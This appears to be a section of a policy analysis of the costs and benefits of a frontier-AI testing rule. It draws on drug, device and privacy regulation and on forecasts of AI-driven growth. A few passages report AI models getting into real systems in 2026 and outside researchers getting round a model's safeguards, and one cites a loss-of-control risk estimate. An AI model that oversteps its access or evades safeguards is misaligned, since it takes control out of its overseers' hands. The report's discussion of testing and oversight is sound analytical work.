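The cost of delay also depends on what companies would do without a rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said OpenAI had told the administration "voluntarily" about its plans. If OpenAI would have delayed Astra by several weeks without a federal rule, those weeks aren't a cost of the rule. But companies can change their minds, and Axios also notes that Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them.

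### When waiting is worth something

Waiting has value if it gives people information that could change what they do. Take the model whose three-month delay costs $250 million, and suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that it has a flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage. If three months of tests would find the flaw 80 per cent of the time, and the developer would then fix it, they prevent an expected $400 million of damage:

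0.05 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $400 million

Suppose delaying a model costs $250 million, and a flaw in it would cause $500 million in expected harm if released. The delay is worth it if the tests would find the flaw more than 50 per cent of the time. If they would find it only 40 per cent of the time, they would prevent $200 million in harm on average, which is less than the delay costs.

The choice of tests matters more than the length of the wait. After Claude models got into real systems in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Another month of the same tests might have found nothing. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. Pauses can be more useful when developers change what they look for. During its freeze in April, Anthropic flagged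 more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems and fixed them before reusing them.

Waiting is also worth less if a developer can monitor a released model and withdraw it before it does much damage. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A developer can compromise by releasing a model in stages. OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, while other users got the rest of the model. If those abilities account for a tenth of the model's extra value, holding them back forgoes a tenth as much value as holding back the whole model.

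Economists disagree about whether learning is a reason to go slower, partly because they assume it comes from different sources. In Gan's model, safety knowledge builds up over time, and half of the learning at the normal rate needs no dedicated computing power. Slowing capability research gives that knowledge longer to build up before each more capable model arrives, so moving computing power into safety research reduces the risk by 25 per cent more when it is taken from capability research than when it is taken from serving customers.

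The advantage of slower progress disappears if safety research is less than about 16 per cent as productive as Gan assumes. Slower progress then mostly prolongs the time spent with dangerous models and teaches developers little about safety. The harm to users can also outweigh the benefits, because slower progress delays everything the finished technology would provide. Gan finds that if a developer can switch its research chips to serving customers as soon as it finishes, taking computing power for safety from customers sacrifices less value than taking it from capabilities research.

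Gan took the main risk figures, including a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI if development goes at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. An agency could use Gan's model to see which assumptions matter, but not to put a dollar value on a month's delay.

Gan also summarises several related papers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster development can lower total risk if standing still is dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) work out a speed limit that adjusts as a company learns both by doing and by waiting. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which companies choose only once between speed and safety, so they can't use what they learn later. Joshua Gans (2025) finds that if people learn about a technology by adopting it, faster adoption is generally better.

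In 2026, some of the most worrying behaviour appeared in tests before release, but it took outside researchers to find the way round Fable 5's safeguards. For each type of danger, an agency would have to judge whether three more months in the laboratory would reveal more than three months of limited use.

The value of the information belongs on the benefit side of the analysis. In the example, the cost of delay stays at $250 million and the $400 million of prevented damage counts as a benefit. If the agency also subtracted the $400 million from the cost of delay, it would count it twice. Avoided disruption is a benefit too. If a review had caught the Fable 5 problem before launch, and the fix had taken no longer than the planned preparations, users would have kept the model for those 19 days.

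## What do other regulated industries show about innovation?

The delay estimates assume that developers would release all the same models under the reference rule, at most three months later. But companies may cancel a product when rules make it slower or more expensive to sell. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for frontier AI, so an agency would have to rely on evidence from other industries. Studies of drugs, medical devices and data protection have found large losses of new products, but these came mainly from requiring approval before sale and from costs that small firms couldn't afford. The reference rule doesn't require approval, and the 15 developers it covers have large budgets.

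### New drugs after 1962

Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected within 180 days that the company had not shown the drug was safe. Congress then required companies to also prove that a drug worked. It removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over clinical trials.

The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of drugs containing a new active chemical fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To test whether the number would have fallen anyway, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to build a model that predicted new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the 1962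 law.

He then estimated what patients had lost, using the prices and market shares of new drugs to work out their consumer surplus (what buyers were willing to pay, less what they paid). One year's new drugs produced a surplus of $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. If that $42 million gap lasted for ever, it would be worth $420 million at a 10 per cent discount rate. After allowing for changes in demand and for money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs, he put the net loss at $330 million to $400 million for each year the law was in force. That was similar to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on prescriptions.

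The weakest part of the study is Peltzman's estimate that patients wasted only $0.4 million in total on one year's new drugs in the first year after launch. He assumed that doctors and patients would abandon a useless drug within four years. The drugs launched just before the law kept their market share, so he concluded that few were useless. But a drug that does nothing can keep selling if patients recover on their own and their doctors credit the drug.

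Peltzman checked his conclusion against the choices of expert buyers. In their first year on sale, drugs introduced just before the law took 14.0 per cent of sales outside hospitals in their categories, but only 5.6 per cent of hospital sales. The hospital share had risen to 11.8 per cent four years after launch, which weakens the first-year evidence that hospitals knew better. California's list of drugs for people on public assistance included 43 per cent of the new drugs from before the law and 29 per cent of those from after it. These experts evidently did not think the older drugs were worse, but they often lacked good trials on which to judge them. The FDA later withdrew hundreds of older products after a scientific review of whether they worked, which suggests that ineffective drugs were a larger problem than Peltzman estimated.

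The size of the fall is also less certain than it looks, because the model estimates four coefficients from 15 years of data. A comparison with Britain gives a smaller fall. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. If American introductions would have kept pace with Britain's without the law, the law cut them by 54 per cent, compared with 66 per cent in Peltzman's model for the same years. Peltzman thought the British comparison understated the effect, because British drug makers also sold in America and might drop a drug that could not win approval there.

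Thalidomide complicates both estimates, because the scandal over the severe birth defects it caused in Europe could have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the 1962 law it helped to pass. Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study, so his net loss does not include any injuries that the law prevented. A 1977 essay on the website of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" policymakers gave this and similar work.

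### Faster reviews and Vioxx

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 gave the FDA deadlines again. Companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide most applications within a fixed time. Approval times fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 months in 2002. In *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of that fall, or six to seven months, to the fees.

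Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used drug sales and review times to estimate the value of the faster reviews. They found gains of $7 billion to $11 billion for producers and $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers. They described the total of $14 billion to $31 billion as equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Both ends of that range work out to $100,000 per year of life, so the years of life were converted from the dollar gains rather than measured in patients.

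Philipson and colleagues weighed this against an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 years of life lost to drugs that the FDA approved and later withdrew as unsafe. They called it extreme because they attributed every withdrawal to the fees and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Even so, the estimate may be far too low, because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had reported to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. These reports implied 1,349 deaths from the painkiller Vioxx.

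Graham and colleagues (2005) instead used the medical records of patients insured by Kaiser Permanente in California. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks across the country, 44 per cent of them fatal, or about 39,000 to 62,000 deaths. At 16 years of life lost per death, the deaths from this one drug amount to roughly 630,000 to 1 million lost years of life, at least twice the highest estimate of the gains from faster review.

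An FDA official dismissed the deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the FDA might have approved Vioxx even without the fees. Vioxx therefore does not prove that faster review did more harm than good, but it shows that one mistake with a popular product can outweigh the benefits of years of faster review. An agency studying frontier AI would face the same difficulty, because millions of people can use a model within days of its release. Several years of quick, harmless releases would reveal little about the chance of a rare disaster.

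A regulator can also make the opposite mistake and reject a good product. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, look for the approval threshold that minimises the expected harm from both mistakes combined. The usual threshold allows a 2.5 per cent chance of approving an ineffective drug. An earlier version of the paper put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer at 27.9 per cent, because patients have no good alternative and little time. For prostate cancer, which kills fewer of the people who have it, 2.5 per cent was too lenient.

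These thresholds depend on how much weight the researchers give each mistake, and the study does not measure how companies respond to a stricter threshold. But its reasoning applies to AI tests, where a single pass mark for every danger would probably be too strict for some and too lax for others. A regulator might accept far more false alarms in a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons than in one for ordinary online fraud.

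### Medical devices

The FDA also has to approve high-risk medical devices, such as heart valves, before anyone can sell them. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) compared the first device of each new type with later ones. The first spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review, which implies about 28 months rather than 21. Fierce Biotech, a trade publication, reports that Stern put the cost of this delay at $6.7 million, compared with an average of $94 million to bring a high-risk device to market.

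Stern found little relationship between approval times and how novel a device was, though new technology might be expected to take longer to understand. Whether the FDA had published instructions for applicants mattered more. The Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published formal guidance for nine types of device.

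Nine is a small number, and the FDA may have written guidance just as its staff were becoming familiar with those devices. The first device of a type may also be hard to review for reasons that measures of novelty don't capture. Still, the result suggests that a regulator can shorten delays by telling companies what to submit, without lowering its standards.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers 2023) examines what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of medical device. The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials, at an average cost of $75 million. Makers of Class II devices have to show that a device resembles one already on sale, which costs $24 million and takes ten months. Makers of Class I devices only register with the FDA. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, and Rogers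 compared the types it moved with similar types it left alone.

| Change in the rules | Patent filings | Entry by new firms | Prices of related procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Up 200 per cent | Up tenfold | No measurable change |
| Class II to Class I | Up 40 per cent | Up 200 per cent | Down 25 per cent |

The FDA, for example, took about ten years to move soft contact lenses out of Class III. A company later patented an improvement that Rogers values at $930 million.

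The looser rules did not lead to a significant rise in serious injuries, and for devices that moved to Class I, injuries fell. Rogers thinks this is because companies lose some of the protection from lawsuits that FDA clearance had given them, so they take more care. The improvement was greatest among large firms, which can't escape damages as easily by going bankrupt. In a later version, Rogers (2025) still finds more innovation and no rise in severe harm. Injuries fell mainly for mature technologies and where companies face more liability.

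This is strong evidence about old devices, but the FDA chose many of them for looser rules because they had caused few injuries. The 2023 version estimates that loosening the rules for every Class II device could bring $132 billion a year in benefits, or 77 per cent of what Americans spend on medical devices. An agency shouldn't rely on that estimate, because it assumes the remaining devices would respond like the ones the FDA selected. A better lesson for AI would be to drop a required test once several years of use have shown that the capability it tests does little harm.

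European evidence is weaker. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, notes that the case against the EU's Medical Device Regulation rested until recently on what companies said about it. According to the review, two studies from 2026 have changed this. One is an economic model in which slow assessment uses up part of a device's patent term. It predicts that three extra years of protection for high-risk devices would raise development effort for the European market by about 13 per cent. The other is a survey of manufacturers, so it also relies on what companies say. The patent result has little bearing on frontier AI, where a developer usually loses the lead to a better model within weeks.

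### Privacy rules and company size

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. It limits how organisations may collect and use personal data, and applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. Companies don't need approval to launch a product, so in that respect the law is closer to the reference rule than drug regulation is.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that about a third of available apps disappeared because of GDPR, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimated that users would lose about a third of their consumer surplus in the long run.

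The missing new apps matter more than the ones that left, because many apps have hardly any users and nobody can tell in advance which new one will become popular. But Google's store is global, so the study had no comparable group of apps that the law could not affect. Changes in Google's own policies could explain some of the exits.

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. European technology firms then got fewer deals and less money per deal relative to American ones, especially if they were young or relied on data. But the comparison can exaggerate the loss. If an investor moves $1 million from a Paris start-up to one in Boston, the gap between the two places widens by $2 million while total investment stays the same. The study also covers only the short run.

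Large suppliers may have gained. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked the outside companies that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the law took effect, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for EU visitors. They were more likely to keep the big ones, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018.

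None of these studies estimates the value of privacy. Suppose an app that tracked its users' movements and sold the data closes because it can't comply. The estimated loss of a third of consumer surplus includes its users' loss of the app but not their gain in privacy. An agency that used the estimate would have to treat it as a cost before subtracting any benefits, and value those benefits separately.

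Many requirements of French employment law apply once a firm has 50 employees. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that firms just below that size were less likely to innovate. Those firms also responded less to growing demand, presumably because growth would have brought them under the rules. The economists estimated that these rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5 per cent. The pattern near the threshold comes directly from company data, but the 5 per cent figure depends on the assumptions of a model of the whole economy.

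No comparable study of the EU AI Act seems to exist yet. Its duties for general-purpose models began only in August 2025, and companies had been preparing for them while the technology and investment were changing fast. A simple before-and-after comparison of European AI firms would mostly reflect those changes.

### Less innovation or different innovation?

A rule can reduce the total amount of research, or it can change what companies research. Suppose a developer moves 50 of its 1,000 researchers from improving its models to designing better safety tests. Its models improve more slowly, but it does as much research as before. The cost to society is the value of the lost improvements, and any value the new tests have is a benefit of the rule.

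Some of the evidence above shows this kind of change. After 1962, American drug makers concentrated on larger markets. The average category in which they launched an important new drug accounted for 3.5 per cent of all prescriptions, up from 1.8 per cent. That was bad for people with uncommon illnesses, whatever happened to the total number of new drugs. After the FDA loosened its rules for medical devices, inventors paid more attention to safety in their patents. The French rules mainly discouraged small improvements and had little effect on major inventions.

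The *Porter hypothesis*, which the business economist Michael Porter developed in the 1990s, goes further and argues that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that partly or more than fully offset the cost of compliance (Porter and van der Linde, 1995). In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) applies a similar argument to AI, claiming that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. Abiri says environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD", but subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped those companies.

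A weaker version of the hypothesis has better evidence. Abiri cites a review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato (2017), which found that environmental rules encouraged cleaner technology and usually had small effects on competitiveness. These findings don't show that the rules paid for themselves. Rules do so only if they lead companies to profitable improvements they had missed. Such missed improvements seem unlikely in the main capabilities of frontier models, since developers compete so hard to improve them. They are more plausible in automated safety tests, which a developer can reuse on every later model.

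*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) offers an example from AI. American export rules limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek responded with methods that need much less computing power. The limits probably pushed DeepSeek towards efficiency, but nobody knows what it would have built with more chips. Companies without such limits became more efficient too. Google, for example, cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold, according to the same paper.

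### Would the reference rule have the same effects?

The drug law reduced innovation partly by stopping companies from selling a product until the FDA approved it. The reference rule requires tests before release but lets the developer decide what to do with the results. If Congress required a licence for each model, the drug and device studies would be much more relevant.

Peltzman's figures also imply that the drug law raised research spending per new drug to about $13.4 million, from the $6.9 million he would otherwise have expected. If the extra cost explained the whole fall in new drugs, a 1 per cent rise in cost would cut the number of new drugs by about 1.4 per cent. In the high case, the reference rule adds 2.3 to 5.7 per cent to the spending of companies just inside the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers. If the same relationship held for AI, the industry would release 3 to 8 per cent fewer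 models, or about one or two fewer of the assumed 25 a year.

Even that estimate is probably too high. The calculation counts drugs lost to refusals and slow reviews as if they were lost to cost, and a developer that has spent $1 billion on a model is unlikely to abandon it over a few million dollars of testing. The estimate is still useful as a check on claims that compliance costs alone would halve the number of new models.

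The GDPR hurt small firms because many of its costs are similar for large and small companies. A developer whose app earns $2,000 a year can't pay a lawyer $5,000. The smaller developers under the reference rule would pay about $3 million to $19 million a year, which matters to a company with no revenue but is a small part of the cost of training frontier models. The app study gives no reason to expect that a third of the industry's developers, or five of 15, would leave as a third of the apps did. The GDPR also took away data that some products needed, whereas the reference rule doesn't restrict training data.

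Uncertainty about what the regulator wants would carry over more directly to frontier AI. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* uses Stern's work to distinguish not understanding a technology from not knowing what an application should contain. Guidance can quickly fix the second problem. Frontier developers have both problems, because they often discover what a model can do only after training it.

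An agency could therefore assume that delays start long and then shorten. If guidance cut a three-month delay by 40 per cent, the same proportion as for devices, the delay would fall to 1.8 months. With benefits growing at 30 per cent a year, the share of benefits lost would fall from 7.2 to 4.4 per cent. User fees might also shorten delays if they paid for enough qualified assessors. The agency would count the assessors' time as a cost of the rule and any resulting reduction in delay as a saving.

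A threshold could also change behaviour, as in France. A company might keep a training run just below 10^26 operations to avoid filing reports. But France has thousands of firms near 50 employees, while only a few AI companies are likely to be near any federal threshold at one time. The agency could ask these companies directly about their plans, although they would have a reason to exaggerate.

All these studies could understate the effect of an AI rule, because other companies build products on frontier models. Holding back one model can delay thousands of products whose makers the rule does not cover, whereas a delayed heart valve rarely holds up other companies' products. An agency would need separate evidence on how easily those companies could switch to another model.

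The table sets out what an analyst could reasonably take from each case for the reference rule.

| Case | Reasonable to assume | Not reasonable to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Drug law of 1962 (Peltzman) | Requiring official approval could greatly reduce the number of new products | A similar fall under a rule with no approval step |
| Faster drug review (Philipson and colleagues) | Deadlines and more reviewers shorten delays | That quick releases without accidents prove the risk is low |
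| Drug approval thresholds (Isakov and colleagues) | The best pass mark depends on the harm from each kind of mistake | That 2.5 or 27.9 per cent suits any AI test |
| First medical devices (Stern) | Delays are longest before the regulator publishes guidance | A delay of 7.2 months |
| Looser device rules (Rogers) | Regulators can relax duties for technology with a good safety record | The same result for new and untested capabilities |
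| GDPR | Fixed costs hurt small firms most | That a third of frontier developers would leave, or that the costs are net of benefits |
| French size threshold | A few companies may stay just below a legal threshold | A 5 per cent fall in AI innovation |
| Porter hypothesis | Developers will invent some cheaper ways to test and secure models | That those inventions will pay for the rule |
| EU AI Act | Nothing yet about its effect on innovation | That the absence of evidence means the effect is zero |

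## Which forecast of AI-driven growth should the analysis use?

The delay estimates used a placeholder of $10 billion a year for the benefits of frontier AI. An agency could replace it with a figure based on forecasts of what AI will add to the American economy. These forecasts range from about 0.05 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, and they cover every gain from AI, while a rule on frontier developers would delay only the gains that depend on new models. With reasonable assumptions about AI's total contribution to growth and the share that depends on new models, a three-month delay to every release would cost about $12 billion a year, within a range of roughly $2 billion to $65 billion.

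### One formula, very different answers

Many of the forecasts rest on a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. It estimates the gain in *total factor productivity* (TFP), which rises when companies produce more with the same labour and equipment:

gain in TFP = share of the economy exposed to AI × share of exposed tasks worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

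Acemoglu assumes that AI could do about 20 per cent of the economy's work, that companies will find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of that, and that AI saves 27 per cent of the labour cost of each task. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so TFP would rise by about 0.66 per cent over ten years, or 0.066 per cent a year. The early studies of AI at work mostly measured easy tasks, so he lowers the ten-year figure to less than 0.53 per cent, the number that *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (2025) quotes.

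*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) applies the same formula and projects that TFP will be 1.5 per cent higher by 2035. Arnon wrote it for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Both forecasts use a study that sorted tasks into five categories by how much of each task AI could do. Much of the difference between the forecasts comes from the tasks of which AI could do 50 to 90 per cent, which Acemoglu leaves out and Arnon counts at 70 per cent. Largely for that reason, Arnon puts the exposed share of the economy at 40 per cent, twice Acemoglu's figure. Arnon also expects the saving in labour costs to grow from 25 to 40 per cent over the coming decades as AI improves.

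The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for Congress, expects AI to add less to growth than Arnon does. Third Way, a Washington think tank, reports that CBO expects AI to raise TFP growth by 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade. Fortune (2026) reports that this would make output in 2036 1 per cent higher than it would be without AI. That is about $470 billion on CBO's projections of output.

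Other economists get larger numbers from similar methods. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) put different published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of TFP growth a year. OECD economists (2025) forecast that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity (output per hour worked) in the most exposed rich countries, including the United States. Goldman Sachs (2023) forecast just under 1.5 points a year, but only for the ten years after companies have widely adopted AI, which may not be the next ten years.

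Anthropic had its Claude model read 100,000 conversations between users and Claude and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The estimates implied that AI cuts the time by about 80 per cent. Anthropic calculated that this would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth if the whole economy adopted current models within ten years. The 80 per cent is probably too high, because the estimates leave out the time people spent checking and correcting Claude's work afterwards. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have mostly found savings of 14 to 56 per cent, and one found that AI made people slower.

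Anthropic (2026) later corrected for two of these problems. Allowing for tasks at which Claude fails reduced the gain to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, and also allowing for bottlenecks reduced it to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, less than half the original. As an example of a bottleneck, if half of a nurse's job is writing notes and half is seeing patients, software that writes the notes instantly can at most double the number of patients she sees. Anthropic sells AI and might be expected to favour high estimates, so it deserves credit for publishing the lower ones. The size of the bottleneck correction is an assumption, though. If workers could easily shift their time to the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain before allowing for failures would be 2.2 to 2.6 points.

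The highest of these forecasts assumes that models keep improving. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) tested professionals on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that each year of progress in frontier models cut the time per task by 8 per cent. Extending that trend and putting it into Acemoglu's formula gives a productivity gain of about 20 per cent over a decade. The calculation holds the mix of tasks in the economy fixed and leaves out changes in prices and wages.

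An agency has to put these figures in the same units before comparing them. RAND splits growth in labour productivity into better-qualified workers, more capital per worker, and total factor productivity (TFP). More capital per worker raises output, but somebody has to pay for the capital, so TFP is closer to the net gain to society. In Anthropic's calculation, 1.8 points of labour productivity correspond to 1.08 points of TFP, a ratio of 0.6. The table applies that ratio to the other labour productivity forecasts. Its last column shows how much output the country would lose each year if every gain from AI arrived three months late, assuming national output of $32 trillion.

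| Forecast | As published, points a year | As TFP, points a year | Yearly loss if all gains are three months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.05 to 0.07 (TFP) | 0.05 to 0.07 | $4bn to $5bn |
| CBO, from Third Way | 0.1 (TFP) | 0.1 | $8bn |
| Arnon, average to 2035 | 0.15 (TFP) | 0.15 | $12bn |
| Anthropic, both corrections | 0.6 to 0.8 (labour) | 0.36 to 0.48 | $29bn to $38bn |
| OECD economists | 0.4 to 1.3 (labour) | 0.24 to 0.78 | $19bn to $62bn |
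| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (TFP) | 0.68 | $54bn |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 (labour) | 0.9 | $72bn |
| Anthropic, original | 1.8 (labour) | 1.08 | $86bn |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 1.84 (TFP) | 1.84 | $147bn |

A good part of the disagreement between Anthropic's corrected forecast and Arnon's is about how quickly companies will adopt AI, which surveys can track as it happens. Anthropic's corrected figure assumes that everybody adopts AI within ten years, but Arnon finds that 40 to 50 per cent of workers typically use a major new technology ten years after its launch. If only 45 per cent of Anthropic's corrected gain arrived in that time, it would be 0.16 to 0.22 points of TFP a year, about the same as Arnon's peak of 0.2 points in 2032.

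### What the 2026 data can settle

AI has had little visible effect on national productivity so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that adoption is growing quickly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They think the recent rise in productivity growth mostly began before generative AI. Luck reports in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that total factor productivity grew by only 0.07 per cent in the year to March 2026, after the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco adjusted for more intensive use of existing workers and equipment.

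This doesn't rule out the larger forecasts, but it does count against any analysis that assumes AI-driven growth of 1 or 2 percentage points a year from the day the rule takes effect. Even Arnon, who expects a meaningful gain by 2035, puts AI's contribution in 2025 at 0.01 points, far too little to detect in national statistics.

Businesses use AI heavily for coding, which is another reason for caution. Anthropic reports that computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 46 per cent of the work that business customers sent to Claude through their own software in November 2025. A company that writes code twice as fast does not sell twice as much software, because people still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it. An agency that measured output by coding speed would therefore overstate the cost of a delay.

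### How much depends on new models?

A frontier AI rule would not stop a hospital or an insurer from making better use of a model already on sale. Anthropic's calculation, for example, assumes that models never improve, so its entire gain comes from wider use of existing ones. A rule that delayed new models would not delay any of that gain.

The *frontier share* is the part of the total gain that depends on models developers haven't yet released. Nobody seems to have measured it, but the forecasts allow a rough estimate. Arnon expects better AI to raise the saving in labour costs from 25 to 40 per cent. If the saving stayed at 25 per cent, the long-run gain would be about 38 per cent smaller, which suggests a frontier share of that size. Arnon also expects the affected part of the economy to grow from 10 to 15 per cent of output, partly because companies will find it profitable to automate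 more tasks. If new models caused all of that growth too, the share would be 58 per cent. Both figures are for the long run, and the share should be lower in the first ten years because models will have had less time to improve.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* points to a higher share for newer models. If AI saves 25 per cent of the time on a task today and newer models cut the remaining time by 8 per cent a year, the saving after five years is 51 per cent, about half of it due to newer models.

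The share is probably rising too. Business customers' requests to Claude succeeded about 60 per cent of the time when the task would take a person less than an hour, but about 45 per cent when it would take five hours or more. Better models therefore have most to add on longer tasks, and Anthropic (2026) reported in June that people increasingly use Claude for long tasks that it carries out with little supervision. A delay would eventually affect companies that never buy the newest model as well, because new abilities tend to reach cheaper models later.

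An agency could improve on these guesses by asking developers how much of their customers' use goes to models less than a year old, and how much worse customers' results get when they have to use an older one. The first figure alone would overstate the frontier share, because many people switch to a new model for work that the old one did well enough.

### Working the example

If AI adds 0.4 per cent to national output every year, and everything it adds arrives three months late, output is always about 0.1 per cent lower than it would have been. A rule delays only part of the gain, so the full chain is:

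yearly cost = national output × AI's yearly contribution × frontier share × share delayed × delay in years

If output is $30 trillion and all gains from AI arrive three months late, the cost is about $5 billion a year if AI adds 0.066 per cent a year to growth, and about $113 billion if it adds 1.5 per cent. Current output is a little higher. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects federal revenue of $5,596 billion in 2026, or 17.5 per cent of GDP, which implies GDP of about $32 trillion.

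The reference rule covers the main American developers, so it would delay most of the new models that Americans use. Carollo and colleagues cite polling from March 2026 in which fewer than 6 per cent of consumers who use AI used open-source models, many of which come from China. The table below assumes that the rule delays 90 per cent of the gains from new models.

| Scenario | AI's contribution (TFP, points a year) | Frontier share | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
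|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.1 | 25% | $0.6bn a year | $1.8bn a year |
| Middle | 0.4 | 40% | $3.8bn a year | $11.5bn a year |
| Fast | 1.5 | 60% | $22bn a year | $65bn a year |

The slow scenario uses CBO's forecast. The fast one falls between Anthropic's original estimate and the estimate in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. The frontier share rises with AI's contribution to growth because it is hard to imagine AI adding 1.5 points a year without much better models. As a result, the cost in the fast scenario is 36 times that in the slow one, although the contribution is only 15 times as large.

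Even in the slow scenario, a one-month delay costs about as much as compliance does in the high case, $620 million a year. But tests that finish before the planned launch cause no delay in any scenario, so an agency may learn more about the rule's cost by studying testing schedules than by refining a growth forecast.

### Why GDP is the wrong measure

Under Circular A-4, agencies measure a rule's benefits by what people would be willing to pay for them, and its costs by what people give up. GDP instead measures the market value of what the country produces. If a lawyer finishes work an hour early because of AI and spends the hour with her children, GDP does not change but she is better off. GDP also mostly excludes what people gain from using a free chatbot to plan a holiday or understand a lease.

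GDP can also rise because of what AI costs to build. Analysts quoted in The Business Times' *Economists boost US growth forecasts for third quarter* thought capital spending on AI might exceed $1 trillion in 2026. The part spent on American construction and equipment adds to GDP immediately, even if the data centres later prove useless. If a rule postponed $10 billion of that construction, GDP could fall for a while, but the steel, electricity and builders' time could be used for something else. The cost to society would be the value lost because AI services arrived late.

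Multiplying a TFP forecast by national output avoids part of this problem because TFP leaves out growth that comes from using more capital. The result approximates the value of the labour and equipment that AI saves. It still leaves out most free use at home, and Arnon's forecast also leaves out new products and changes in quality. The $12 billion may therefore understate what users would lose. The figure also needs a downward adjustment, because the 2003 circular focuses on costs and benefits to people in the United States and some American developers' profits go to foreign shareholders.

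Adding other measures to GDP to capture benefits it misses can count some benefits twice. Suppose an insurer pays a developer $1 million a year for a model that costs $400,000 a year to run. The model saves staff time worth $5 million, which they use to produce $5 million of other services.

- Society gains $4.6 million, the $5 million of services less the $400,000 cost of running the model.
- The insurer gets $4 million of that gain and the developer gets $600,000 in profit.
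- Adding the developer's revenue ($1 million), the insurer's gain ($4 million) and the rise in GDP ($4.6 million) gives $9.6 million, more than twice the true figure.

An agency therefore has to choose between adding up users' gains and developers' profits and starting from national productivity. If it starts from productivity, it can still add the consumer surplus from personal use, which the productivity figures leave out, but not the gains of companies that use AI, which those figures already include. It also can't add the earlier estimate based on the $10 billion placeholder, because the new estimate replaces it. If the agency values health gains separately, it has to take any health care savings out of the productivity estimate.

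### Explosive growth and the risks that come with it

None of the forecasts in the first table allows for AI that speeds up research across the economy. If AI helped scientists find better technologies, including better AI, each gain could bring the next one sooner. Carollo and colleagues think AI already appears to be speeding up research and development, but they don't estimate by how much.

Economists disagree about whether AI would lead to explosive growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the main models. Aghion and colleagues (2017) found that the sectors hardest to improve still limit growth, even if AI takes over the production of ideas. In a model by Jones and Tonetti (2026), work that still depends on people slows growth. Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that growth could accelerate without limit despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Explosive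 growth is also possible in Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), in which spending on computing power lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for more computing power.

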